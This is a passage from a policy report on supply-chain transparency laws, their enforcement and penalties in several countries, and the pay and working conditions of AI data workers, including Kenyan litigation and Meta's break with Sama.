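The rule changed purchasing by companies that kept buying. Baik and colleagues found that the share of certified smelters in companies' supply chains gradually rose, and that a smelter gained customers once an industry scheme had certified it. Companies moved further towards certified smelters when more people downloaded their reports. But the change took years, and in 2014 only about 7% of companies reported strong due diligence, according to Sarfaty's *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains*. Maciá found that the number of companies reporting a higher risk of funding the conflict rose over the first three years of reports, which could mean worse sourcing or more honest reporting.

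The rule's future is uncertain. Since 2017 the regulator's staff have not recommended enforcing the duty to trace minerals (Mondaq, *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026*). In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged President Trump to consider ending the disclosure requirements, or at least to revise or waive them.

Withdrawal has also occurred outside Congo. *Migration of Global Supply Chains* found that after countries introduced compulsory reporting on environmental, social and governance matters, companies there chose more new suppliers in countries with weaker enforcement and less public information about companies. On due diligence laws, a speaker at an event described in LSE's *Due Diligence on Trial* said that Cambodia's exports to Germany fell by almost a fifth after the German act came into force, while its exports to less regulated markets rose. That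 comparison suggests that buyers moved away, although trade between two countries can change for many other reasons.

### How poor statements can accompany real effects

Most early statements under California's act gave little detail, yet suppliers to covered companies improved. One explanation is that companies start to act before they write their statements, because a manager who has to describe the company's audits must first check whether it does any. HKU Business School reports that companies acted early to avoid exposure by activists. Their lawyers could still advise them to publish as little as possible about what they had done.

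Effects can also differ between companies in ways that an average doesn't show. An average improvement of 15% could mean that every covered company's suppliers improved by 15%, or that a quarter of them improved by 60% and the rest not at all. She's results suggest something closer to the second case, with the largest effects where campaigners and investors were watching. Clothing and footwear retailers, which such groups had watched for years, also wrote the most detailed Californian statements and had the largest falls in share price. A few companies can therefore respond seriously to a law while most publish a short statement and continue as before.

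The third possibility is that ratings of suppliers reward written policies, in which case a study of ratings may partly measure the same paperwork as a study of statements. The fall in violations and the changes in takeovers and outsourcing make it unlikely that the whole response was paperwork, but they don't show how much workers gained.

### Whether the same pressures exist in AI

The leading AI developers have brands at least as well known as those of most clothing companies. One of Chilton and Sarfaty's objections is also weaker for AI developers. A clothing company may sell thousands of products from hundreds of factories, so shoppers can learn little about one shirt from a statement about the company. An AI developer sells a few models, and a statement about its human feedback would apply to all of them. But shoppers' interest in workers faded within a month even for ordinary household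 purchases, and there is no reason to expect more interest from people who use a chatbot at work because their employer pays for it.

Business customers and campaigners would have to supply most of the pressure. Companies without famous brands can face it too. Yu gives the example of Amphenol, which makes electronic components. KnowTheChain, a campaign group, gave it 9 points out of 100 in a 2018 ranking on forced labour, and shareholders asked the company for more transparency. A similar ranking of AI developers would be easy to publish because there are few of them, but it would need comparable facts about each one. Investors can put requests for transparency to a vote only at companies whose shares they hold.

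Outsiders cannot observe the suppliers of data work. Researchers could study the effects of California's act because they could identify many of the companies' suppliers and find records about them. When a ratings company extended its coverage to smaller American companies in 2017, suppliers that scored badly lost business, according to Darendeli, Fiechter and colleagues (2022). Li and colleagues found from 5,330 assessments of garment factories in five countries that publishing each factory's results by name improved compliance even with standards for which inspectors did not publish results. Campaigners could not rate AI developers' vendors in this way unless a law required the developers to name them.

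Inspecting feedback vendors might avoid part of this problem. Nobody can tell where a mineral came from once a smelter has melted it, so the certification scheme checks smelters instead of finished phones. Human feedback also loses its origin when a developer pools comparisons from several vendors. A limited number of vendors connect developers with a very large number of workers, and inspecting those vendors would be easier than tracing each judgment in a finished model.

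The Congolese experience is a warning that workers may lose work before any benefits of disclosure reach them. Developers could move general labelling to another country as easily as electronics companies replaced Congo's tin. They would find it harder to replace people who judge harmful text in a local language, or pharmacists who check medical answers. The risk of withdrawal is therefore probably highest for the workers with the least bargaining power.

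Work could also shift to home-based freelancers, much as activity shifted to gold in Congo. If a law required detailed disclosure about vendors' offices but little about platforms, developers could reduce their legal risk by moving work to the platforms. Less of the work would then be done in offices, where an inspector can count the workers and ask about their hours, and more in homes that nobody can inspect this way.

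## Enforcement and compliance

Suppliers to companies covered by California's supply chains act seem to have improved, although the act carries no fines. Many companies under the British and Australian laws publish poor statements or none, and the two governments have done little about it. Both now plan to introduce fines, which could lead companies to disclose more or only to produce more paperwork.

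### Who checks, and with what powers

The table shows each law's position in December 2026, before the reforms that several countries plan.

| Law | Who enforces it | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California, supply chains act | State Attorney General | Court order to comply |
| UK, section 54 | Home secretary, through the courts | Court order to comply |
| Australia | Responsible minister | Public naming |
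| Canada | Labour ministry | Fine of up to C$250,000; directors can be personally liable |
| Norway | Consumer Authority | Fines |
| Germany | Federal export control office | Fine of up to €8 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; exclusion from public contracts |
| France | Civil courts, if somebody sues | Court order, with payments for delay; damages |

If a British company publishes no statement, the home secretary can ask the High Court for an injunction ordering it to comply. No home secretary has done so in more than ten years, according to *Modern Slavery Act*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. Even a successful application would achieve little, because the company could comply by stating that it has taken no steps against modern slavery. According to *Ten years on, the UK must step up on modern slavery* (Bolton, 2025), an estimated 40% of companies covered by the law were publishing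 nothing by 2019 and faced no consequences.

The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Impact Assessment* (2026) gives the current level of non-compliance with the British law as "unknown". Coverage depends on turnover, which changes every year, and nobody publishes a list of the companies above the threshold. California's government has less excuse for not knowing, because its tax authority sends the Attorney General a yearly list of companies that must disclose.

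In 2018, both houses of Australia's parliament rejected a Labor party amendment to add fines, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. SBS reported that the government instead let the minister demand an explanation from companies that fail to report. A company that ignores the demand risks having its name published on the official register. The register can also include statements that do not comply with the law, so a statement's inclusion does not prove that it complies. The Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner, who advises companies but cannot fine them, says that hundreds of entities still submit poor statements or fail to report.

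Canada's law has allowed fines since it took effect, but the authorities laid no charges and issued no enforcement orders in 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Government of Canada's Fighting Against Forced Labour and Child Labour*. The number of reports filed on time fell by almost a quarter, from 5,650 in 2024 to 4,313 in 2025 (Blakes' *Canada's Modern Slavery Act Highlights from the 2025 Annual Report to Parliament*). Some companies may have filed late or realised that the law did not apply to them, so the fall does not measure how many broke the law. In July 2026 responsibility for the law moved from the public safety ministry to the labour ministry, a change the government expects to bring in more expertise on labour policy (Canadian Jewellers Association's *Supply Chain Act's Bulletin Summer 2026*).

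In Norway, enforcement can start with a written request for information from a member of the public. The company normally has three weeks to answer, and if it ignores the request, the person who asked can complain to the Consumer Authority. The authority can order the company to answer and fine it if it still refuses. A union could therefore ask Microsoft about time limits for raters without already knowing that anything was wrong, and it would get either an answer or grounds for a complaint.

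Germany's law has the heaviest penalties of the seven. Fines can reach 2% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €400 million, and a large enough fine can also exclude a company from public contracts for up to three years. For a developer that sells to government departments, exclusion could cost more than the fine. But the bill that would abolish the annual report would also limit fines to the most serious breaches.

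France has no regulator for its Duty of Vigilance Law, and its Constitutional Council struck down a proposed fine of up to €10 million in 2017, before the law took effect. Enforcement therefore depends on lawsuits. A union or campaign group first gives the company formal notice and, if nothing changes within three months, can ask a court to order it to comply.

The first judgment to order changes to a company's plan came in December 2023, when a Paris court ruled against the postal group La Poste. A union had sued after undocumented migrants were found working for subcontractors that handled parcels. The court ordered La Poste to map its risks in more detail, assess its subcontractors and set up a complaints system in consultation with unions. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025.

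Of the cases brought under these laws, the La Poste case comes closest to the problem of data work, in which a well-known company buys labour through intermediaries and says little about it. The court required the company to identify the risks, not just state that they existed. However, the case took years, and the union, the workers, the company and the court were all in France. People who label text in Nairobi would need a French organisation to take up their case.

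Governments can vigorously enforce forced labour rules on goods at a border. Bolton reports that American authorities stopped 6,947 shipments on these grounds in the nine months to June 2025. Some American import bans have led to compensation for workers, although Gonzalez De Aguinaga (2025), in *Effectiveness of forced labour import bans (updated)*, considers the evidence on such bans limited and mixed.

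### Why the countries are hard to compare

Filing rates differ between places with similar penalties, so penalties do not determine compliance. California and Britain both rely on court orders. Within days of California's law taking effect, 87 of 105 Californian retailers (83%) had posted a disclosure, but researchers found 2018 statements from only 36% of large British fashion and textile companies. Australia has no fines either, yet the share of top companies' statements with an A grade rose from 3% to more than half. In Canada, which does have fines, the number of reports filed on time fell.

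Differences in the samples explain some of this. The Californian companies were all publicly listed, whereas many of the British ones were private and less used to publishing anything. The Australian grades cover only the country's largest listed companies, which investors and journalists watch closely. Australia also requires statements to cover set topics and keeps them in a single public register, where a missing statement is easier to notice than on a British company's website. The Canadian figures are counts rather than rates because nobody has published a reliable total of the companies that should file.

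The comparison shows that companies' compliance can vary widely even when penalties are the same, and that a fine written into law does not guarantee more reports. It cannot show that fines fail, because a government that never imposes them has not tested their effect.

Britain could soon provide a better test. If its planned fines take effect, researchers could follow the same companies before and after the change and compare them with similar companies in a country whose rules stayed the same. They would need a list of covered companies compiled before the first fine, but the Home Office does not have one.

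### Reviews and reforms in Britain

A review for the home secretary in 2019 and a House of Lords committee in 2024 both called for stronger enforcement of the British disclosure law, criticising its optional reporting topics and lack of sanctions. *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, a brief from the legal research institute BIICL, reports that the government accepted most of their recommendations but acted only on those that required no new law. *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*, by New, Smit and colleagues, records that ministers promised a central registry in September 2020 and fines in January 2021. The registry opened in 2021, but the fines did not appear in a bill until more than five years after they were promised.

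In July 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that section 54 had failed to keep products of forced labour out of the country. HSF Kramer reports that the committee wanted effective sanctions, a right for victims to sue, and a rule that companies could no longer comply by stating that they had done nothing. That December the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner published a model law under which a regulator could fine companies up to 5% of their worldwide turnover. A private member's bill from June 2026 would allow fines of up to 10%, but its prospects are uncertain.

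The government's own Immigration and Asylum Bill is much milder. It would require companies to submit their statements electronically within six months of their financial year-end. A company that failed to comply without a reasonable excuse could be fined up to £1 million or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses* (2026). Later regulations would set out how officials investigate, warn companies and hear appeals. Electronic filing may be as important as the fine, because officials could see at once who had filed.

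A company could still comply by admitting that it does nothing about slavery, and the Home Office confirms that the law would require no minimum level of action. BIICL therefore expects more companies to publish statements but expects little improvement in their content. This prediction is reasonable for general topics, although a director may hesitate to sign a public admission that the company has no policy.

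Official analysis does little to show whether the bill's approach is the best one. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) rated the impact assessment "not fit for purpose" because of its evidence, not the merits of the policy. EIN's *RPC gives ‘red’, ‘not fit for purpose’ rating for two measures* reports that the Home Office compared its plan only with doing nothing and did not properly explain its cost estimates for the supply chain changes.

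Reporting reforms no longer satisfy many of the people who asked for them. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *The Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of respondents wanted penalties for companies that fail to prevent labour exploitation. Preventing exploitation is a much broader duty than publishing a statement, and the strongest British penalty currently on offer is for inadequate reporting. The due diligence law that the government announced in a written statement to Parliament in November 2026 would move towards the broader duty by requiring the largest companies to address the risks they find.

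### Reforms in Australia and New Zealand

Australia's reforms follow a review of its Modern Slavery Act by John McMillan, a law professor and former ombudsman. *Proposed modern slavery reforms to reshape corporate compliance obligations* (Phillips, Ryan and Harvey, 2026) notes that the government published the review in May 2023. McMillan found no hard evidence that the act had yet brought meaningful change for people in modern slavery, and he recommended penalties for companies that fail to report or give false information.

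In July 2026 the government announced civil penalties for breaches of the reporting rules and a new criminal offence of failing to prevent modern slavery. Neither is law yet. In *Australia modern slavery legal reform*, Linklaters expects the government to aim for 2027, probably followed by a transition period.

The new offence would apply to companies with annual revenue above A$100 million. Prosecutors would have to prove that slavery, servitude, forced labour or debt bondage had occurred and was connected to the company's suppliers. Two of the three options in the Attorney-General's Department's *Strengthening Australia’s legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (2026) would not require them to prove that the company knew. The company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the abuse. Suggested maximum penalties include three times the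 benefit the company gained or, if that cannot be calculated, 10% of annual turnover.

The proposal covers services as well as goods, so it could apply to a developer whose vendor held workers in debt bondage. But it leaves out deceptive recruiting, which Australia's reporting law includes. Neither covers low pay or short time limits.

New Zealand has considered a modern slavery reporting law with penalties from the start. Its bill provides for civil and criminal penalties for missing or misleading reports but does not require due diligence, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Australia moves to strengthen its modern slavery laws*. A parliamentary committee proposed limiting directors' liability (Human Resources Director's *Modern Slavery Bill reported back* (2026)). The next parliament will decide what happens to the bill.

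Trade policy may explain why governments are acting now. The American government cited Britain's weak safeguards against forced labour to justify new tariffs, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). The United States also threatened tariffs of up to 12.5% less than two weeks before Australia's announcement, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia new modern slavery offence proposed* (2026) notes. This pressure concerns imported goods, so data workers would benefit only because the British and Australian proposals also cover services.

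### What a penalty is worth as a deterrent

A simple way to estimate a penalty's deterrent effect is to multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it. A 10% chance of a $2,500 penalty has an expected cost of $250, while a 1% chance of a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €150,000. A company that cares only about money will break the rule if doing so saves more than the expected cost.

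California's AB 2013, a law on AI training data, contains no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to rely on the state's general unfair competition law, under which the Attorney General can seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's AI Act, which also covers training data, allows fines on companies that supply general-purpose models of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

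The table applies the same calculation to a developer with an annual turnover of 10 billion, in whichever currency the law uses. It includes Canada and Germany to show the size of their fines, although neither country's law covers every AI developer. The last column shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to cancel out a saving of 100,000.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Chance needed to cancel a saving of 100,000 |
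|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2013, one violation | $2,500 | $25 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Canada | C$250,000 | C$2,500 | 40% |
| UK, proposed | £100 million | £1 million | 0.1% |
| Germany | €200 million | €2 million | 0.05% |
| EU AI Act | €300 million | €3 million | About 0.03% |

The Californian figure depends on what a court counts as a violation. In some consumer cases, courts have counted each affected customer as a separate violation. If a developer had 10,000 affected customers, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, and a 10% chance of paying it would mean an expected cost of $2.5 million. But a developer could argue that one missing web page is one violation, and the correct count will remain uncertain until a court rules on AB 2013. Shen and colleagues also note that breaches are hard to spot because the law sets no standard format, and that California's government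 has few AI specialists.

Judges and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, so expected costs would be lower than those in the table. The chance of a fine is also a guess. After ten years without an enforcement action, a British company could reasonably treat that chance as close to zero, and a higher maximum would then make little difference. The first few fines would probably change companies' estimates more than raising the maximum from 1% to 5% of turnover.

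Even a large fine cannot make companies disclose information that the law does not require. The AI Act does not require developers to disclose data workers' pay or time limits, so a developer could comply fully and still tell the public nothing about the people who provide its feedback.

### Lawsuits over what companies say

Private lawsuits, which could make up for inactive regulators, have mostly failed under Californian law. The shopper who sued Costco over Thai prawns lost. In 2015 a federal court also dismissed a claim that Nestlé should have told buyers of its cat food about forced labour in the Thai fishing industry. The court reasoned that California's legislature had already decided in the supply chains act what companies must disclose, so shoppers could not use general consumer law to demand more.

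In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the chocolate maker Mars had no duty to print a warning about child labour on its wrappers, because the labour conditions did not affect how the chocolate worked as a product. A customer who sued an AI developer for not disclosing its raters' pay could expect to lose for the same reason. A claim that rushed raters had made the model's medical advice unsafe would be stronger, because it concerns the product, but the customer would have to prove that the rushed work caused the unsafe advice.

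AB 2013 gives private parties little more power to enforce disclosure. Someone can sue over a missing disclosure only if it caused them to lose money. They can recover that loss or obtain an order to comply, but cannot collect the civil penalty. A data worker would find it nearly impossible to prove such a loss. If a vendor failed to pay for rejected tasks, the vendor caused the loss, not the developer's incomplete disclosure.

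Disclosure can also create legal risks. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may prefer a small penalty for silence to a larger claim under copyright or privacy law. Suppose a full description of a dataset would add one percentage point to the chance of a $100 million copyright judgment. The expected cost of publishing it would be $1 million, while the expected cost of withholding it would be $250 if there were a 10% chance of the Californian penalty. Labour disclosures create a similar problem if a company must admit that a vendor underpaid workers, who could then sue.

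Since September 2025, a large company can face an unlimited fine under British law if an employee or associate commits fraud for its benefit and the company had no reasonable procedures to prevent it. HSF Kramer warns that a deliberately misleading modern slavery statement could count as such fraud. This should discourage a developer from inventing vendor inspections. But as long as the topics in these statements remain optional, the safest legal advice is to write less. The Immigration and Asylum Bill would make the topics compulsory, which would reduce the advantage of leaving them out.

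Liability can discourage companies from investigating as well as from publishing. Under a law that took effect in Britain in June 2026, a company can be criminally liable for an offence that a senior manager commits at work. HSF Kramer gives the example of a manager who knows that a supplier uses forced labour and keeps placing orders. Because the offence depends on the manager's knowledge, a cynical company might prefer its managers not to ask. Australia's proposed offence would remove most of the advantage of not asking if it did not require proof of knowledge, because a company that had not investigated would still be liable and could not show that it had taken reasonable steps.

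### Do penalties make statements worse?

Business groups argue that penalties lead companies to put paperwork before people. The Business Council of Australia made this objection to the planned criminal penalties, Kelly reports, and said they would add to an already substantial burden. The worry is plausible, because a company that could be fined over a statement will ask lawyers to review it, and lawyers tend to remove anything that a prosecutor or a worker's lawyer could quote.

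However, companies already write defensively without the threat of fines. More than half of the first Californian disclosures covered no topic in detail, and many early Australian statements left out the best-known risks in the company's own industry.

The effect also depends on which conduct the law penalises. Suppose one developer files nothing, another files two pages of stock phrases, and a third reports that it found illegal recruitment fees at a vendor and had them repaid. A fine for missing statements affects only the first developer, which can avoid it by copying the second. BIICL expects this outcome in Britain. If admitting a problem exposes a company to legal action, however, the third developer carries the greatest risk and has the most reason to copy the second.

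Australia's proposed defence would give the third developer some protection, because its inspection and the repaid fees would be evidence that it took reasonable steps. The government is also consulting on deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend a case while the company meets agreed conditions. These could encourage companies to report abuse they discover. Neither measure would do much about stock phrases in companies' statements. To reduce their use, a regulator would need enough staff to read the statements and the power to reject any that leave a question unanswered.

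## Working conditions of data workers

A regulator needs to know what problems data workers have to notice when a developer's statement leaves out a serious one. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, press investigations, lawsuits and small surveys. Nobody has a complete list of data workers to sample from at random, so researchers recruit volunteers through unions, worker groups and social media, which probably attracts people with complaints. Secrecy agreements keep other workers from taking part. These studies can establish that a problem exists and explain how it arises, but their percentages do not describe data workers in general.

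### Vendors and their largest clients

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together buy data work from at least 30 vendors, according to Silva's 2026 investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but many recruit workers worldwide. Silva compiled the list from press reports, union statements and company publications, so it is probably incomplete, and it doesn't show how much work each vendor does.

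Many vendors depend on a few clients, and a single client can provide between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Each client uses several vendors and can move work between them. In 2024 Google ended a contract with Appen, one of the larger vendors, that brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. A year earlier, American workers on that project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the pay rise led it to end the contract. Appen cut at least 100 of its own staff, but nobody outside the company knows how many freelancers lost work.

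Workers can also lose work for reasons unrelated to their own work. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google stopped using the company, reportedly to keep its plans from a competitor. OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale AI, though Fortune (2025) reports that it had begun before the deal. A month after Meta's announcement, Scale AI announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

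Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on how they treat workers, has assessed four of the 30 vendors, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen and Scale AI told Silva that their workers now earn at least the local minimum wage.

### Pay at both ends of the market

Developers once bought mostly simple labels from large crowds, but they now also hire professionals to write and judge difficult answers. In 2025, vendors such as Mercor advertised work for doctors, lawyers and scientists at roughly $50 to more than $100 an hour, although these rates don't show how many paid hours a specialist will get. The simpler work continues because new products keep needing new data, as Fairwork's founder, Mark Graham, argues in Verdict's *Workers powering the AI industry face terrible conditions*.

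*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A degree did not guarantee specialist pay or work. One interviewee with a PhD had seen a vendor recruit biology experts and then give them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

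In Kenya, the pay research group WageIndicator ran a survey with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' organisation. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from 57 responses. Adjusted for hours, 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage legally covers their work. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover their living costs plus the internet access, power and insurance that self-employed workers pay for themselves. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that its workers earn the local minimum wage even when many of them cannot live on it.

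The table lists these figures alongside reports by AFP (2025) and The Standard (Hong Kong), workers' estimates in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, and cases in GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026). The Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, wrote the 2026 report for GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency, drawing on published research, interviews and consultations in Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

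| Workers | Pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, lawyers and scientists | Roughly $50 to more than $100 an hour | Advertised rates, 2025 |
| American data workers | Median of $15 an hour | Survey of 160, AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Freelancers on Outlier, a Scale AI platform | About $4 to $5 an hour, counting unpaid time | Estimates by two workers, AlgorithmWatch |
| Informally employed workers in poorer countries | $1.50 to $2 an hour in some cases | Cases collected by GIZ |
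| Workers in Nairobi who label harmful content | About $1.50 an hour | Press report, The Standard (Hong Kong) |
| A Venezuelan freelancer in Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | One worker's account, AFP |

The figures are not directly comparable, because living costs differ and some rates leave out unpaid time. They still show that hourly pay among people called "data workers" varies by a factor of more than 50. If a developer published one average for everyone who worked on its model, a few hundred well-paid doctors could raise it enough to hide how little most of the workers earn.

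### Unpaid hours, time limits and lost accounts

Hourly rates also overstate pay when a vendor counts only the time spent on tasks. In the American survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. A worker paid the median $15 an hour for 29 hours earns $435 before tax, but another eight hours of unpaid waiting would reduce the real rate to $11.76 an hour. More than half of respondents also took unpaid tests to qualify for work, sometimes for projects that then gave them none. Women in the Kenyan survey worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month.

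Many vendors set an estimated time for each task. Of the 69% of American respondents who had to meet these estimates, more than half said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A former Outlier worker had two hours to get a model to break its rules and would earn nothing if they failed. That payment rule penalises people for testing a model that is hard to break, even though its developer wants it to be.

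GIZ reports that some offices employing data workers demand 98% or 99% accuracy, and that workers who miss their targets can lose bonuses worth 50% to 70% of their total pay or have to work unpaid overtime. In the Philippines, some managers cancel a whole team's days off when one member falls short. Most of these details come from Equidem, a human rights organisation that published a study of workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines in May 2025. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre puts the sample at 116 people, while IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, an article by one of the researchers, mentions 113 interviews. Interviews on this scale show that such penalties exist in several countries, but not how common they are.

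Freelancers can suddenly lose all their work. In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Automated systems flag many of these accounts. One Outlier worker who asked why they had lost access got only what looked like a template reply. They returned three months later because a manager they knew intervened. Another interviewee described a colleague who lost their account and almost $1,000 in earnings, and waited two years to get the account back.

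In Kenya, some office workers spend time "on the bench", off work without pay but required to stay on call. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* explains that this effectively stops them from taking another job. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, says that others can work for a full month, go unpaid and have nobody to report it to.

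### Harmful material

Seventy per cent of the American respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. One worker said opting out could leave them with no tasks. Only 1% had a time limit on such work, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

Data work can cause severe harm. A Kenyan labeller named Asia, now an official of the Data Labelers Association, told 404 Media that months of labelling pornography left him with insomnia, post-traumatic stress and sexual problems that affected his marriage. Former moderators in the GIZ consultations described paranoia and difficulty returning to ordinary social life. Support is sometimes only nominal. Participants said that in Indonesia, breaks for mental health count against a worker's productivity score,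 or the worker has to make up the time unpaid.

These accounts are strong evidence that the work injures some people, but they don't establish how many. To find out, researchers would need to compare the health of data workers with that of similar people in other jobs. Much of the evidence also concerns social media moderators, who may see more violent material, and for longer, than people who label text for chatbots. In the Kenyan survey, six in ten workers called their work mentally exhausting, but they answered during mass layoffs, when job insecurity was an obvious cause.

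### Secrecy agreements and organising

Secrecy agreements have a legitimate use, since a rater may see a model months before its release. But in the African consultation, workers said managers treat the agreements as a ban on discussing distress, even with colleagues. Clients reinforce this secrecy. Silva found that Amazon checks the vendors on its cloud marketplace for security and for signed secrecy agreements, but found no sign that it checks working conditions.

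Organising is also harder for data workers because they may work from home, for different vendors, on short contracts. They have had some success. The Data Labelers Association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and now has about 1,100. Contract workers on a Google project won a collective agreement that includes six weeks' severance pay and a ban on invasive monitoring. In January 2026, workers in Dublin who train AI for Meta through the vendor Covalen went on strike for union recognition and better pay. But American media reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a vendor for Google's Gemini models, had fired raters after they complained about pay and conditions.

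Researchers are also trying to obtain records that don't depend on workers' memories. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used the EU's data protection law, which lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. Several of the researchers are former moderators or union organisers. Vendors' files can include a worker's productivity, accuracy and screen time, which could confirm or contradict a claim that the worker had only seconds for each item. An auditor checking a developer's statement would want the same files.

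### Kenyan workers in court

Kenya became the best-known case because of Sama, an American outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. Sama moderated most of Facebook's content for Africa (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI's Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling text to make ChatGPT less toxic. American contractors earned about $15 an hour for work on the same product.

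Moderators sued Meta and Sama, alleging that the companies had dismissed and blacklisted them for trying to form a union. The companies replied that Kenyan courts had no authority to hear the case. In September 2024 an appeal court ruled that Meta can be sued in Kenya, according to GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026). The court did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

Parliament could make such claims harder to bring by passing a 2024 bill that would protect technology companies from liability for how their contractors treat workers. One GIZ report describes the bill as existing law, and the other describes it as a proposal. Workers were still campaigning against it as a bill in September 2025.

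The litigation has grown since then. Thirty former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) over trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). More than 100 former workers want companies held to account (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*). In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) presents the central question, whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed, as still open.

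### Meta's break with Sama

By the time the Oversight Lab made its demands, Sama was closing down. In February 2026, Swedish newspapers had published accounts by Sama workers who labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses to train its AI. Some of the footage showed people having sex or using the toilet. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that they had six days' notice.

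Public explanations for the break differ. Sama said that client programmes evolve and that it had tried without success to keep the work, according to Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026). The Slop, a little-known news site, quotes Meta as saying that Sama did not "meet our standards". HapaKenya (2026) suggests that lawsuits and regulators had made the relationship too troublesome. The timing fits three possible motives: Meta may have wanted to punish the leak, correct a real failure at Sama or distance itself from bad publicity. Press attention very probably influenced the decision, but no public document shows how much.

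Sama then went into liquidation because of lawsuits, according to a letter to its creditors that Perrigo (2026) reported on 9 November in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Workers with claims against Sama may now recover little, which makes Meta's liability much more important to them.

Sama's case gives other vendors little reason to admit researchers, since a vendor that refused would have had no score for campaigners to quote. Sama invited Fairwork to audit it in 2023, when it met none of Fairwork's principles. Its score rose to 5 out of 10 after it made changes, then fell to 3 in the 2024–25 assessment, although Fairwork (2025) still listed improvements that Sama had made.

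### Which findings amount to forced labour

The Forced Labour Convention of 1930, the basis for most national definitions, defines forced labour as work that someone extracts under threat of a penalty and that the worker has not offered voluntarily. The penalty can be non-violent, such as withholding wages or threatening to report a migrant to the authorities. Low pay is not a penalty in this sense, and generally neither is the lack of a better job. The International Labour Organisation also lists warning signs, such as deception, withheld wages and excessive overtime. Each is a reason to investigate, but one sign alone doesn't prove forced labour.

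The table applies this definition to the main findings.

| Finding | What could make it forced labour | Does the evidence suggest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay too low to live on | A threat that keeps the worker in the job | Usually not |
| Unpaid waiting, tests and training | The same | Usually not |
| Earnings lost with a suspended account | Withholding pay to make someone continue working | Usually not, because the worker loses access to the work |
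| Unpaid overtime after a missed target | Penalties that leave no real choice to refuse | Possibly, in some offices |
| Unpaid time on call | A penalty for leaving or taking another job | Possibly, depending on the contract |
| False descriptions of the job | Threats or debts that prevent people from leaving once they learn the truth | Possibly, especially for migrants |
| Trauma from harmful material | A threat that makes people continue with it | Not by itself; possibly where refusal brings a penalty |

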